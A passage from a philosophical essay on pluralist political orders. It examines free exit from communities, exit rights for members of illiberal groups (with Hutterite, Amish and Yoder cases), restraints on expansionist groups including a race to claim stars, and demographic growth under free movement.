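An example shows why ignoring such preferences matters. Suppose A and B live in a religious town. A values a town united in its faith at 10. If B leaves, A will have only a sect without her, which he values at 4. B values the united town at 2 and a secular town at 8.

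| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both live in the united religious town | 10 | 2 |
| A lives in the sect, B in a secular town | 4 | 8 |

Under the framework, B leaves, and the result is (4, 8) rather than (10, 2). Both outcomes add up to 12, so even someone willing to compare A's units with B's could not choose between them by adding. Even if A valued the united town at 1,000, B would still leave, because the outcome depends on whether B prefers 8 to 2, and A's wish that B live in the faith has no weight, however strong it is.

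A can still try to persuade B to stay, by arguing with her or offering her something in return. If they can trade the units in the original example, A would pay at most 6 and B would accept no less than 6, so neither could gain from a bargain. If A would pay up to 1,000, they could easily reach one. But then A's wish counts only as far as he can pay for it, and a poor man who cares just as much about B's soul could not offer her enough to stay.

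Free exit applies equally to A and B, since either may leave and neither may make the other stay. But A could propose an equally symmetrical rule that nobody may leave without the neighbours' consent. Under that rule A and B have the same power over each other, and the result is (10, 2). Free exit suits preferences that a person can satisfy without the neighbours, while the consent rule suits preferences for staying together. Symmetry alone gives no reason to choose one rule over the other.

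Nozick would probably reply that A has lost nothing he was entitled to. He discusses a similar case in which almost everyone wants to live in a communist community, so no other kind can survive. A dissenter then has to conform, but Nozick says that nobody has violated his rights, because he has no right to other people's help in making his nonconformity possible. A is in the same position, since he can have the town he wants only with B's cooperation and has no right to that cooperation. Nozick also says that knowing that others don't conform may make a person very unhappy without harming him.

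This reply is fair in that Nozick gives the same answer to the lonely dissenter and the abandoned believer. Anyone who thinks people do not belong to their neighbours will find it convincing. But it again rests on rights, so it can't show that the framework is neutral between those who accept such rights and those who think B's first duty is to God and her community.

Bader would avoid appealing to rights and say that wishes like A's do not count because they can't all be satisfied together. It isn't clear that this excludes A, whose wish is about the town he himself lives in. If that makes his preference self-regarding, then two self-regarding preferences conflict, and the framework cannot satisfy both. Under the circular definition of stability, A's sect even qualifies as his utopia, although it gives him 4 when he wanted 10, because the only town he prefers to it would not last.

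Bader could answer that he assesses only a community's institutions, and that A's town has the same laws with or without B. But A believes that a whole people living under God's law is a different kind of institution from the remnant left behind when others leave. Whether A's preference counts depends on who is right, and A's view comes from his religion.

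## Does a right to leave protect people in illiberal communities?

B, who wanted to leave the religious town, was an adult who knew what the secular town was like and would be accepted there. Many people in strict communities lack these advantages. A girl of fifteen may own nothing, may never have met anyone who left, and may believe that outsiders go to hell. An exit right gives her the same legal freedom as B. Defenders of voluntary communities often cite this freedom to explain why a common authority may leave an illiberal community alone, so it matters whether she can use it.

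### Two archipelagos

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas pictures a free society as many competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities above them. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts this with the usual view among left-liberals, who would give minority groups special rights to protect their culture but expect them to respect their members' liberal rights. Kukathas would instead give groups no special rights and let them run themselves as illiberally as they like. Members who won't follow the rules can leave, or the group can exclude them.

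Kukathas cares most about conscience. As Norton points out, freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by beliefs they may never have chosen. Kukathas's example is Fatima, the wife of a Malay fisherman, who did not choose her religion or her role and does not want another. He thinks she has the freedom that matters because nobody makes her act against her conscience. In an earlier article, *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he also requires a wider society that is willing to accept people who leave, which a group cannot provide by itself. But he gives outsiders no power to impose reforms on a group, even to help members who would find it hard to leave.

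The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives his central authority much more to do. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Some settlers ban slurs, others ban business regulation, and people who want to lose weight ban open boxes of donuts at work. A united government, UniGov, stops the colonies from invading one another or damaging one another's climate. It also lets each colony decide how much outside media to admit.

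UniGov's most important job concerns children. Alexander imagines conservative Christian settlers whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she wants to leave, she can go to a UniGov embassy, which flies her to another colony for free. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns the town down. Alexander thinks even this is "not nearly enough", because an abused child may not know that she can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray her parents. So UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every colony. All children must take a class that describes the other colonies, gives them a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and tells them where to apply to leave. The capital admits anyone, so everyone who leaves has somewhere to live.

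Alexander says that UniGov does "very very little" apart from its work with children and taxes, but to the believer, the work with children is most of what matters. Her colony may ban films and television, but it must admit UniGov's teacher. The list of colonies that the children learn starts with the capital, which Alexander calls an "inoffensive, neutral option." The believer would say that children go there to lose their souls. Alexander also sets no minimum age for an exit request, so it isn't clear what the embassy should do if a nine-year-old asks to leave because she is angry about her chores.

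The tax power burdens some of the people who leave. Parents might move to a colony with high taxes and excellent schools, then go home once their children have grown up. UniGov would charge such people extra tax in their new homes. Alexander notices that a woman who fled an oppressive town might then have to subsidise it, and suggests that she pay UniGov instead, though she would still owe the tax.

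### Who can use the right

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin made the best-known objection to relying on exit. She argues that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to, and that in many traditional groups these members are the women. Girls may get less schooling than their brothers, or schooling that prepares them only for housework and motherhood. Many marry young, to a man their family has chosen, and a wife who leaves may lose her children. Girls also learn to defer to others, so that by adulthood they can hardly imagine leaving.

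According to Okin, women's lesser ability to leave also hurts those who would rather stay, because people listen to a member who can credibly threaten to go. If sons can leave and daughters can't, the elders have more reason to please the sons. Alexander relies on the same mechanism when he predicts that exit will discourage oppression. In his example, factory owners will at least let their workers form a union if the workers can move to the communally owned factory down the road. He may be right about factories, but Okin's argument explains why the daughters of a strict community might benefit much less from a right to leave.

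Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but conclude that freedom from coercion is not enough, because people also need the capabilities to leave, which somebody has to provide.

The legal philosopher Leslie Green doubts that even a usable right to leave would settle much about members' other rights. In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), he discusses minorities within minorities, such as gay members of a conservative church. Most people are born into their religion or culture, and leaving is risky and disorienting. He argues that a member's failure to leave therefore doesn't show that she stays voluntarily, at least not in a sense strong enough to cancel the rights she would otherwise have. In *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, Zucker (2022) credits Green with an influential critique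 of the market model of exit, which treats a member much like a customer who can shop elsewhere.

Alexander's evidence supports Green here. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, and moving to Canada is not much harder, but few of them move for better policies. He attributes this to their property, friends, family and jobs. We therefore can't infer that everyone who stays in Texas consents to its laws. A member of a closed community has the same ties, and probably most of them are to people who would stop speaking to her if she left.

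### What leaving costs

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry sorts the costs of exit by what a state may do about them. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself. An excommunicated Catholic can no longer receive the Church's sacraments, and no government can restore them. Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom to avoid the leaver, for example by no longer inviting her to dinner. Barry thinks a government could try to stop them but shouldn't. External costs are those the group has no right to impose, as when an employer fires a woman for leaving his church. Barry thinks the state may act against these.

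A made-up example shows how far this would help. Suppose a woman values life in her community at 2 and life outside at 8. If she left, she would lose sacraments worth 3 to her, company worth 4, and work and property worth 5. She stays, because 8 − 12 is less than 2. If the state made up for all of the lost work and property, leaving would be worth 8 − 7 = 1 to her, and she would still stay. To change her decision, the state would have to make her friends keep seeing her or give her something she values at more than 1. Forcing her friends would violate their freedom, and the believer would call the offer a bribe.

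Associative costs can also have the same effect as force. In Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017), white residents form an association that shuns a black family and ostracises any white person who won't join in. Each of them only chooses whom to mix with, which a liberal state normally allows, but the result is an "apartheid-like" order that some citizens cannot in practice escape. Barry's division works well when someone loses a few old friends, but badly when every employer and landlord within reach shuns them.

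There is little evidence on how people fare after leaving such communities, but it suggests that leaving can do serious harm. Using American survey data, the sociologists Christopher Scheitle and Amy Adamczyk found in *High-Cost Religion, Religious Switching, and Health* (2010) that people who had left demanding groups, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, were more likely to report poor health than people who had left other religions. Some of them may have been ill or unhappy before they left, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to leaving.

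### Hutterites and Amish in court

Hutterites live in farming colonies where, as History of Rights explains, all property belongs to the church. In the 1960s, several members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba adopted the teachings of the Radio Church of God. The colony expelled them, and they asked the courts for a share of its assets. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused. Justice Ritchie, writing for the majority, held that the colony was an arm of the church and that its members had no claim to the farm's profits. He also found that the colony had followed its own rules in expelling the men. They therefore lost their home and livelihood and received nothing for their years of work. Justice Pigeon dissented because he thought a church may not make rules that in effect take away its members' freedom to change their religion.

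The Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992) gave members somewhat more protection. Daniel Hofer Sr. claimed to have invented a hog feeder, but another colony had patented a similar one, and he refused to stop making his. His colony told him to eat and worship apart from the others. When he refused, they told him he was expelling himself. A majority of the Court held that Hofer had not resigned, and that the colony had to give him notice of the charge and a chance to answer it before expelling him. Because it had not done so, he remained a member.

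But the majority would have asked only whether the colony had followed fair procedures, not whether he deserved expulsion. They also thought the colony might be entitled to recover the property that he and his supporters had accumulated. Justice McLachlin would have accepted that he expelled himself freely, knowing the consequences. On that reasoning, a community can describe many of its expulsions as exits, and a right to exit doesn't protect a person who wants to stay.

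Even the right to a fair procedure is narrow. The Catholic Register's *Supreme court ruling a boost for religious freedom* (2018) reports a unanimous judgment that courts should not decide a religious group's rules. Randy Wall, an estate agent, had been expelled by his congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses and said that he lost his clients when fellow Witnesses shunned him. In a later case, a Toronto church had expelled five members who complained that it was doing too little about an allegedly heretical movement. According to iNFOnews' *Members of Ontario church cannot sue over expulsions from congregation*, the court again found that they had no legal recourse. Hofer's position was stronger because his membership gave him a right to live on the colony's land and to receive its support.

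The leading US case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), was about schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. It fined two Amish fathers and one from a related Mennonite church five dollars each for taking their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after eighth grade. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation and their own. The US Supreme Court ruled for them on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Amish taught their teenagers practical work, and that one or two more years of school would add little. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared. Burger considered this speculative, since he expected employers to welcome reliable, hard-working people.

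Justice Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school. He wanted the courts to ask the other two. Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, so the case did not depend on what the children wanted. That may be correct as law, but resolving the dispute between the parents and Wisconsin does not show whether an exit right protects these children.

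Burger's confidence about leavers also depends on what a community teaches in place of high school. An Amish carpenter who leaves can use his trade anywhere. In 2022 the New York Times reported that a large Hasidic boys' school in Brooklyn had given state tests in reading and mathematics to more than 1,000 pupils in 2019, and all of them failed. A boy from that school has the same legal right to leave as the carpenter, but he would find it much harder to support himself.

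### The dilemma

These objections can be put together into one argument against relying on exit:

1. The common authority may leave an illiberal community alone because its members are free to go.
2. This reason covers a member only if she knows that she could live elsewhere, can get there, and can support herself when she arrives.
3. A bare exit right guarantees none of this, and a community can bring up its children without it.
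4. If the authority does nothing more, some members are trapped, and the reason in step 1 does not cover them.
5. If the authority does guarantee it, it has to provide schooling, information, money and a place to go, even where the community believes that such an upbringing ruins children.

Critics usually describe step 5 as imposing a liberal upbringing on everyone. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* describes the widespread assumption behind this criticism, that people need autonomy before they can leave. If that is right, the common authority has to teach every child to question her parents' beliefs.

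Kukathas can reject the argument at step 2. He thinks the authority leaves communities alone because it has no business ruling on how people should live, not because their members have consented to stay, and that this remains true when leaving is hard. He also distinguishes the freedom to leave from the cost of leaving. A well-paid executive may find it very expensive to resign, but she is still free to do so. This answers some of what Barry says about costs. It doesn't answer Okin's point about upbringing, because a girl who can't imagine another life doesn't consider what leaving would cost.

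He also replies that an authority strong enough to rescue children may be wrong about what they need. Australia and Canada took many indigenous children from their families, and officials often said that this was for the children's good. A central authority's mistake takes effect everywhere at once, while a mistaken community harms only its own members. Kukathas acknowledges and accepts that the society he proposes could tolerate groups that leave children illiterate, arrange their marriages and deny them ordinary medical care.

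The argument about power is a good reason to limit UniGov's teachers tightly, but it applies to parents and elders too. A child in a closed community lives under an authority that controls her food, schooling and company, and she can't appeal to anyone else. Splitting a country into a thousand such communities disperses power across the country but doesn't reduce her community's power over her. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, observes that raising a child in any culture implants that culture in her. Leaving her education entirely to her parents is therefore no more neutral than sending a teacher.

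Kukathas's position isn't neutral for adults either. If the common authority may not judge how people should live, it is hard to see why it may judge that a community must let apostates go. He would answer that holding them forces them to act against their conscience. But this ranks the apostate's conscience above the elders' authority, which isn't neutral, just as Nozick's appeal to rights wasn't in B's case.

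Still, the second half of the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because outsiders can provide much of what a leaver needs. An embassy, a bus fare and a town that admits strangers don't change how anyone in the community lives. Giving leavers money is harder if it comes from the community. Suppose a colony of 100 people has assets of $10 million, mostly in land. If 20 leave with equal shares, the colony owes them $2 million and may have to sell its fields, which would endanger the common life of the 80 who stayed. A grant from general taxes would give the leavers a start without forcing the colony to sell land. The believer would dislike paying for the grant, but she might also dislike paying for many other things a state does.

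People also don't seem to need a liberal upbringing before they can leave. The men of the Interlake Colony grew up as Hutterites and left their church for another with strict rules of its own. Afterwards, they lacked property. People in their position need to read the language of the surrounding country, do arithmetic, know that they can legally leave, and have some skill that outsiders will pay for. A school can teach all this without telling them that an independent life is best, or even that their parents might be wrong. Such schooling would require much less of a community than Alexander's class on the "non-brainwashed" view of the world.

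The believer may have no objection to arithmetic, but she still rejects the authority's purpose in teaching these things, which is to let a child later leave against her elders' wishes. As with the common school, some children who would otherwise have stayed will also leave. So this part of the dilemma remains, and a defender has to argue that a child's future ability to leave matters more than her community's wish to keep her. That view is reasonable, and most parents outside such communities would probably share it, but it isn't value-neutral.

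Better schooling also does little for a woman who wants to stay and be treated decently. Zucker argues that many women don't want to give up their whole world, and that state intervention often brings them further financial and emotional distress. She thinks theorists see only two options, leaving and state intervention, because they overlook how the state itself helps make the women vulnerable. Infants and the suffering-reducer's animals can't leave under any conditions. Protecting them requires rules about how the community may treat them, which Kukathas doesn't let outsiders impose.

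## What may a pluralist order do to groups that want to expand?

A strict community that only wants to keep its own members can live beside others for centuries. A pluralist order, in which many ways of life exist under common rules, has more trouble accommodating a community that also wants its neighbours' members or land. Such a group may end the order if nobody restrains it, but officials who restrain it because of its beliefs are taking sides between conceptions of the good.

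### Popper and Rawls on the intolerant

In a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper described the paradox of tolerance: "Unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance." If tolerant people won't defend their society against the intolerant, he argued, the intolerant will destroy them. But he thought it unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as people can answer them with argument and public opinion can keep them in check. He claimed a right to use force because the intolerant may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to arguments, and teach them to reply with "fists or pistols".

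The political scientist Yascha Mounk argues in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper did not advocate censorship, and points out that Popper barely returned to the subject. Popper's limit supports this reading, but the end of the note, reproduced in Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015), fits it less well. There Popper puts any movement that preaches intolerance outside the law, and wants to treat incitement to intolerance as a crime, like incitement to murder. He may have meant only movements that have already given up argument, but he doesn't repeat that condition.

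In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others deny it equal liberty, because people can complain only on principles they accept themselves. But the others still may not suppress it merely for being intolerant, since they do accept equal liberty and need a reason of their own to restrict anyone's. Rawls allows them to restrict the sect only when they sincerely and with reason believe that their own security and that of free institutions are in danger. He hopes that a sect living under free institutions will gradually come to value them. If it starts out too strong or grows too fast for that to happen, he says, philosophy alone can't settle what to do.

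If 20 people in a town of 1,000 preached that unbelievers should lose the vote, Rawls would leave them alone. If there were 450 of them and they gained 50 a year, he might not, even though they preached the same doctrine. His test depends on the danger a group poses rather than on what it teaches, which makes it more neutral than a ban on preaching intolerance. It still puts equal liberty above everything the sect cares about.

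### Four ways to grow

The people Popper and Rawls worry about are mostly Nozick's imperialistic utopians. Nozick admits that his framework can't satisfy them, least of all those who are content only if somebody else isn't. He expects missionary and existential utopians to support the framework. But even existential utopians, who only want their pattern to be available, may want a great deal of room for it, and a group can expand without forcing or persuading its neighbours.

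Conquest is the simplest case. Nozick's central authority exists largely to stop communities from invading one another and seizing people or property, and almost every pluralist would give it that job.

Nozick has no objection if a missionary faith converts everyone in a region without force. If they all signed away their freedom under the framework, he says, the framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age, and then start again. So the missionaries may convert every living adult but may not bind the children, whom they probably care about most. They may also apply economic pressure through secondary boycotts, refusing to deal with anyone who deals with the target, which Nozick considers legitimate. He expects a boycott that needs everyone's cooperation to collapse because somebody will always gain by breaking it, but a disciplined church might keep one going for much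 longer than the landowners he discusses could.

Population growth involves even less pressure on outsiders. Parents with eight children attack nobody, although their descendants may eventually outnumber everyone else's. To prevent this, an authority would have to police births, which is a worse intrusion than many of those the authority protects people from. How much other communities lose depends on how land is divided. Large families crowd only their own community if its territory is fixed, but if land is allocated by population, each birth slightly reduces the other communities' share.

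A group can also claim resources that nobody owns. A settler who fences off an empty valley injures no one and takes nothing from any owner, but shuts out later arrivals. Few such valleys are left on Earth, but almost everything in space is still unclaimed.

The usual ban on force covers only conquest. A group that never breaks it could still convert, outnumber or fence in all the others.

### The race for the stars

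Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what would happen if nobody enforced property rights over unsettled stars. Colonists land at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars, which belong to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes colonies make their own decisions and their values vary or change over time. If this continues long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those with the highest sustainable average speed, because they will have left everyone else behind.

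Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds, and *A* is the number it must launch for an average of one to survive the trip. The colony's line can continue only if *N*/*A* is at least 1. Suppose also that each generation moves a distance *x* in time *T*, which includes both the stay and the flight. Selection at the frontier then favours whoever reaches the highest speed, *x*/*T*, while meeting that condition. Any comfort that takes time or resources from launching seeds lowers the speed.

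Suppose each flight covers ten light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and one seed in 50 survives. A colony that only builds seeds has 50 ready after 30 years, so its line advances ten light-years every 50 years. A colony that also builds schools and concert halls needs 100 years to make 50 seeds, so its line advances ten light-years every 120 years. After 1,200 years, the first line is 240 light-years out and the second is 100. The first line has then claimed the stars ahead of the second without using force.

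Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, so resources that can't support rapid growth would remain. But colonists who fell behind and kept the frontier's values would hurry to catch up rather than stay to build a lasting civilisation.

This result would worry even the maximiser, who wants to fill the universe with flourishing lives and not merely occupy it. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines two civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who turn star systems into homes for rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who care only about expanding as fast as possible. The size of the Locusts' advantage depends on what share of a star's resources the race takes. If launching seeds at top speed takes a thousandth, the Eudaimonians can launch theirs first and use nearly everything else for happy lives. If it takes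 almost everything, they must choose between supporting happy lives and gaining territory.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on fast settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives competition plenty of time to shape their behaviour. Colonists who travel very far in one flight would go through few generations and could use limited resources. Hanson doesn't regard the wildfire as inevitable either. He thinks the mix of behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era (*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, 2008). They would need some rule about who may take what.

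### Who may claim an unowned star?

There is little existing law on this question. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* summarises the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as allowing every state to explore and use space but none to claim sovereignty there. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online forum post, notes that companies may nonetheless mine asteroids under American law and the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding agreements between states. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, describe declining international acceptance of space as a global commons. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) defends the idea and blames its decline on corporate lobbying.

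An early claim could matter a great deal even within the solar system. The forum post describes a race to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, in which builders use energy from the first collectors to mine material for more. By the post's estimate, the collecting area would grow about 80-fold in four years. A rival who started after those four years would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The model is speculative. One commenter objected that most of the technology doesn't exist, and another suspected that growth on Earth would settle the contest before anyone reached space. But whatever the exact numbers, a head start is worth more when growth compounds.

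Three rules for unclaimed resources are "first come, first served", equal shares, and a moratorium on claims. Suppose 100 people can reach 100 stars. Ten are maximisers whose ships are ready to leave. Sixty are believers who want to found settlements under God's law but need decades to prepare. The other 30 want every star left as it is.

| Rule | Stars for the maximisers | Stars for the believers | Stars left alone |
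|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First come, first served | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares per person | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Moratorium, while it lasts | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under "first come, first served", a tenth of the people get everything because they were ready and wanted a lot. It is also unclear what counts as coming first. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet, or the whole uninhabited universe. He allows a claim only if it leaves others no worse off than if the thing had stayed free for everyone to use, so nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. This limit might save the last few stars for the believers. It wouldn't help people who want the stars empty, because they lose something with the first claim, and Nozick doesn't count distress at how others live as a harm.

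Equal shares are a compromise that suits the believers, but the people who wanted all 100 stars left alone get 30 quiet stars among 70 busy ones, which may be worth very little to them. The authority also has to decide whether to give equal shares to communities or to people. If every community gets the same amount, a community can double its share by splitting in two. If every living person gets the same amount, people born later get nothing of their own. If the authority divides everything again in each generation, the groups with the largest families gain. The suffering-reducer also objects that animals receive no share under any of these versions, and that owners may fill their stars with miserable animals.

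A moratorium gives the 30 everything they want for as long as it lasts. The others have some reason to accept one too. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a rush of independent settlement could make it much harder for humanity to agree on anything later, including a period of reflection. But it also says that serious delays sometimes require more international agreement than anyone can get.

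MacAskill's *How to make the future better*, part of his series for Forethought, suggests temporary or conditional norms. For example, states might agree to limits on the use of space resources that apply only once the space economy reaches one percent of the size of Earth's. Maximisers lose far less under a temporary ban than under a permanent one. But unless people agree on how to divide the resources before the ban expires, perhaps by bargaining, they return to "first come, first served", and the stars go to the groups that built ships during the ban.

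### Does a ban on aggression favour anyone?

A defender of the framework could set aside the question of the stars and claim neutrality only for the ban on aggression, because it binds everyone alike. Neither the believer nor the maximiser may invade the other. But a ban on preaching would also bind everyone alike, so symmetry doesn't show that the ban on aggression is neutral, just as it didn't decide between free exit and the consent rule.

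People also can't tell what counts as aggression until they know who owns what. Suppose a company starts mining an asteroid, and a patrol acting for all humanity removes its machines. The patrol is the aggressor if asteroids belong to whoever gets there first, but if they belong to everyone, the company has taken common property and the patrol is defending it. The two sides could therefore end up fighting even if both sincerely supported a ban on aggression.

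A better defence of the ban on conquest than symmetry is that war destroys things that people with almost any outlook value, and the victors may be wrong. MacAskill sees no reason to think that people with the correct moral views are more likely to win a contest of force. A believer can accept this and remain certain of her views, unless she thinks God guarantees victory to the faithful. The argument fails only with someone who thinks he is right and expects to win. A pluralist order will restrain him anyway, and its defenders should admit that they think he is wrong about what he may do to other people. Most people share that moral judgment, but they share no comparable judgment about having large families or being first to claim a star.

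### Who stops the enforcer?

Somebody has to enforce even the narrowest ban. Nozick asks how people should choose the central authority in his framework and ensure that it does its job and nothing else, but he says he has nothing special to add to the standard writings on federations and on checks and balances. This leaves a large gap in the framework, because an authority strong enough to stop any community from conquering the rest may be strong enough to conquer them itself.

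A pluralist order also has to decide when a group is dangerous. An invading army is easy to recognise, but Popper and Rawls would sometimes let officials act before one exists. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), leaders of the American Communist Party appealed against their convictions for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The trial judge had told the jury to convict only if the defendants intended an overthrow "as speedily as circumstances would permit". If they did, he said, the danger was sufficient as a matter of law, which left the jury to decide what they intended but not how much of a threat they were. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions.

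The year before, in a message published by the Truman Library (1950), President Truman admitted that Americans had sometimes abandoned their own ideals of freedom "in an excess of zeal for our safety", then called communism the most acute threat of the day. Officials can know this history, sincerely believe that the present danger is different, and be mistaken, so Rawls's requirement of sincerity does little to restrain them. His other requirement, that they have good reason, helps only if someone independent can check the reasons. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), 18 years after *Dennis*, the Supreme Court limited punishment for advocating force or lawbreaking to incitement likely to produce imminent lawless action. This limit required judges who could overrule the government.

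Distance makes the problem worse. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. To guard a star, an enforcer would have to reach it before the settlers, and so win the race it was meant to prevent. It would then hold more stars than anyone else. It could instead control every launch from the solar system, which would take fewer ships but give one body a veto over everyone's plans.

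People could divide that power among several governments, but they would still have to choose what happens when the governments disagree. A unanimity rule would let a single government keep the stars empty forever if the rule applied to settlement, or open them to all if it applied to bans. Majority voting would give groups another reason to grow, because the outlook with the most votes would win. An automatic trigger would leave officials less discretion, and economists could at least estimate whether the space economy has reached one percent of Earth's. MacAskill's other suggested trigger is the start of an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in the abilities of AI, but governments that wanted to keep launching could dispute for years whether one had begun.

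## Which communities grow when people can move freely?

Even if no community attacks another or fences off empty land, some will grow and others will shrink, because people move and have children who stay or leave. Over several generations, these private decisions could change which ways of life exist under a framework of voluntary communities, even though the framework's rules treat them all alike.

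### Rich leavers and poor joiners

Wolff takes up a question from Peter Singer's *The right to be rich or poor* (1975), a review of Nozick's book. Singer asked how a community that redistributes a lot of wealth would survive beside communities that don't. Its rich members would leave if they cared more about money than about their principles, and poor people from ruthless capitalist towns nearby would apply to join.

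In a town where 20 people earn $100,000 a year, 80 earn $20,000, and everyone shares the total equally, each person gets $36,000. If ten of the high earners leave, the share falls to about $28,900. If 20 people with no income then join, it falls to about $23,600. Each remaining high earner now gives up about $76,400 a year instead of $64,000, so they have more reason to leave than the first ten had. Once all the high earners have gone, the share is $16,000, and even the people who earn $20,000 would do better on their own.

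The town could prevent this by keeping the property of those who leave and turning away poor applicants. Wolff thinks both measures may undermine the ethos that led people to join. A town founded on a duty to help the poor can hardly justify turning them away. And if its members think everyone has this duty, it is hard to see why they should let the rich escape it by moving.

Communities also need land, and owners may sell to outsiders. Wolff imagines a small farming community whose members sell their land to try to become corporate raiders. When they want their old life back, land prices have risen and they can't afford to buy again. He expects communities to compete for existence as firms do, so that those with the most purchasing power spread and the rest dwindle to a few niches. City centres have ended up with much the same shops in a similar way, though possibly nobody wanted that. Nozick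 had said that his framework might contain no functioning capitalist institutions, but Wolff predicts something close to nineteenth-century capitalism, with haphazard charity for the poor.

Wolff describes a plausible mechanism but gives no data, and much depends on who owns the property. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) mentions the Hutterites as a group that has grown despite many defections. Their colonies keep the common property when members leave. So a community that shares its wealth can survive free movement, but the Hutterites do this by making it very expensive to leave.

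### Births and retention

The Hutterites grew because they had so many children, about nine per woman in the 1985 study that Bostrom cites. The Amish population is growing too. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), about 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. Converts contribute almost nothing to this growth. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that he and his colleagues had found only 154 people who joined over the past 70 or 80 years. But Amish women have 6.1 children on average, compared with 1.5 for American women in general, and about 85 percent of people born Amish stay. Stone and Anderson found just over six children per woman in each of two separate large databases.

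Israel's Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews have grown even faster. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2022* put their growth at around 4 percent a year, the highest rate of any population in developed countries. The Jerusalem Post reported the institute's 2025 figures, which show that Israel has about 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3 percent of Israelis, and that 57 percent of Haredim are under 19.

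A short calculation shows what such differences can do. If a group starts with a share *p* of the population and grows at a rate *g* while everyone else grows at a rate *m*, the two are equal in size after

*t* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *m*)) years.

Suppose the group starts with 1 percent of the population and grows 3 percent a year, while the majority grows 0.5 percent. Then *t* is ln 99 divided by ln(1.03/1.005), or about 187 years. In a country that starts with a million people, the group would grow from 10,000 to about 2.5 million in that time, and the majority would grow from 990,000 to about the same size. If 1 percent of the group's members also leave each year, its growth falls to about 2 percent and it takes about 310 years to match the majority (ignoring what the leavers add to the majority). If about 2.5 percent left each year, the group would stop gaining on the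 majority.

An exit right therefore does less to limit such a group than one might expect. If an Amish woman has 6.1 children and 85 percent stay, the community keeps about five of them. It needs only about two to maintain its size, so two-thirds of each generation could leave without shrinking it. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, could by contrast replace themselves only with converts and adopted children, so they fell from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful now.

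We shouldn't treat 187 years as a forecast, because growth rates can change. The Amish grew by an average of 3.2 percent a year between 2017 and 2026, but by only 2.5 percent in the last of those years. Haredi women now have 6.5 children on average, according to Israel National News, but the Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) predicts that this will fall to 4.3. Anderson says nobody has yet rigorously explained why Amish families have stayed large while nearly everyone else's shrank, so it is hard to say how long they will stay large. Still, large changes could happen within a generation, as in the projection Tercatin reports in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*.

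The believer's community may outgrow all others if its members have families as large as those of the Amish, even though she has assumed so far that it would shrink if people were free to leave. The suffering-reducer is in a worse position. People who worry about what a new person might suffer may decide to have no children, so a town of them would need a steady supply of converts to last.

Retention raises a more awkward problem for defenders of free exit. Alexander hoped that the threat of exit would discourage oppression, but a community that makes leaving hard can outgrow one that doesn't. Suppose two communities are the same size and women in both have six children each. One teaches its children trades and tells them about life elsewhere, and 40 percent leave. The other does neither, and 15 percent leave. The first keeps 3.6 children per woman and the second 5.1, so after four generations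 the second is about four times as large. A high retention rate can also mean that people are happy where they are, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Can good values compete?

Bostrom had already considered a more extreme version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines uploads, human minds running on computers, which can copy themselves at will. Selection among them would be very fast. A group that doubled relative to everyone else every week would go from 1 percent of the population to half in under seven weeks.

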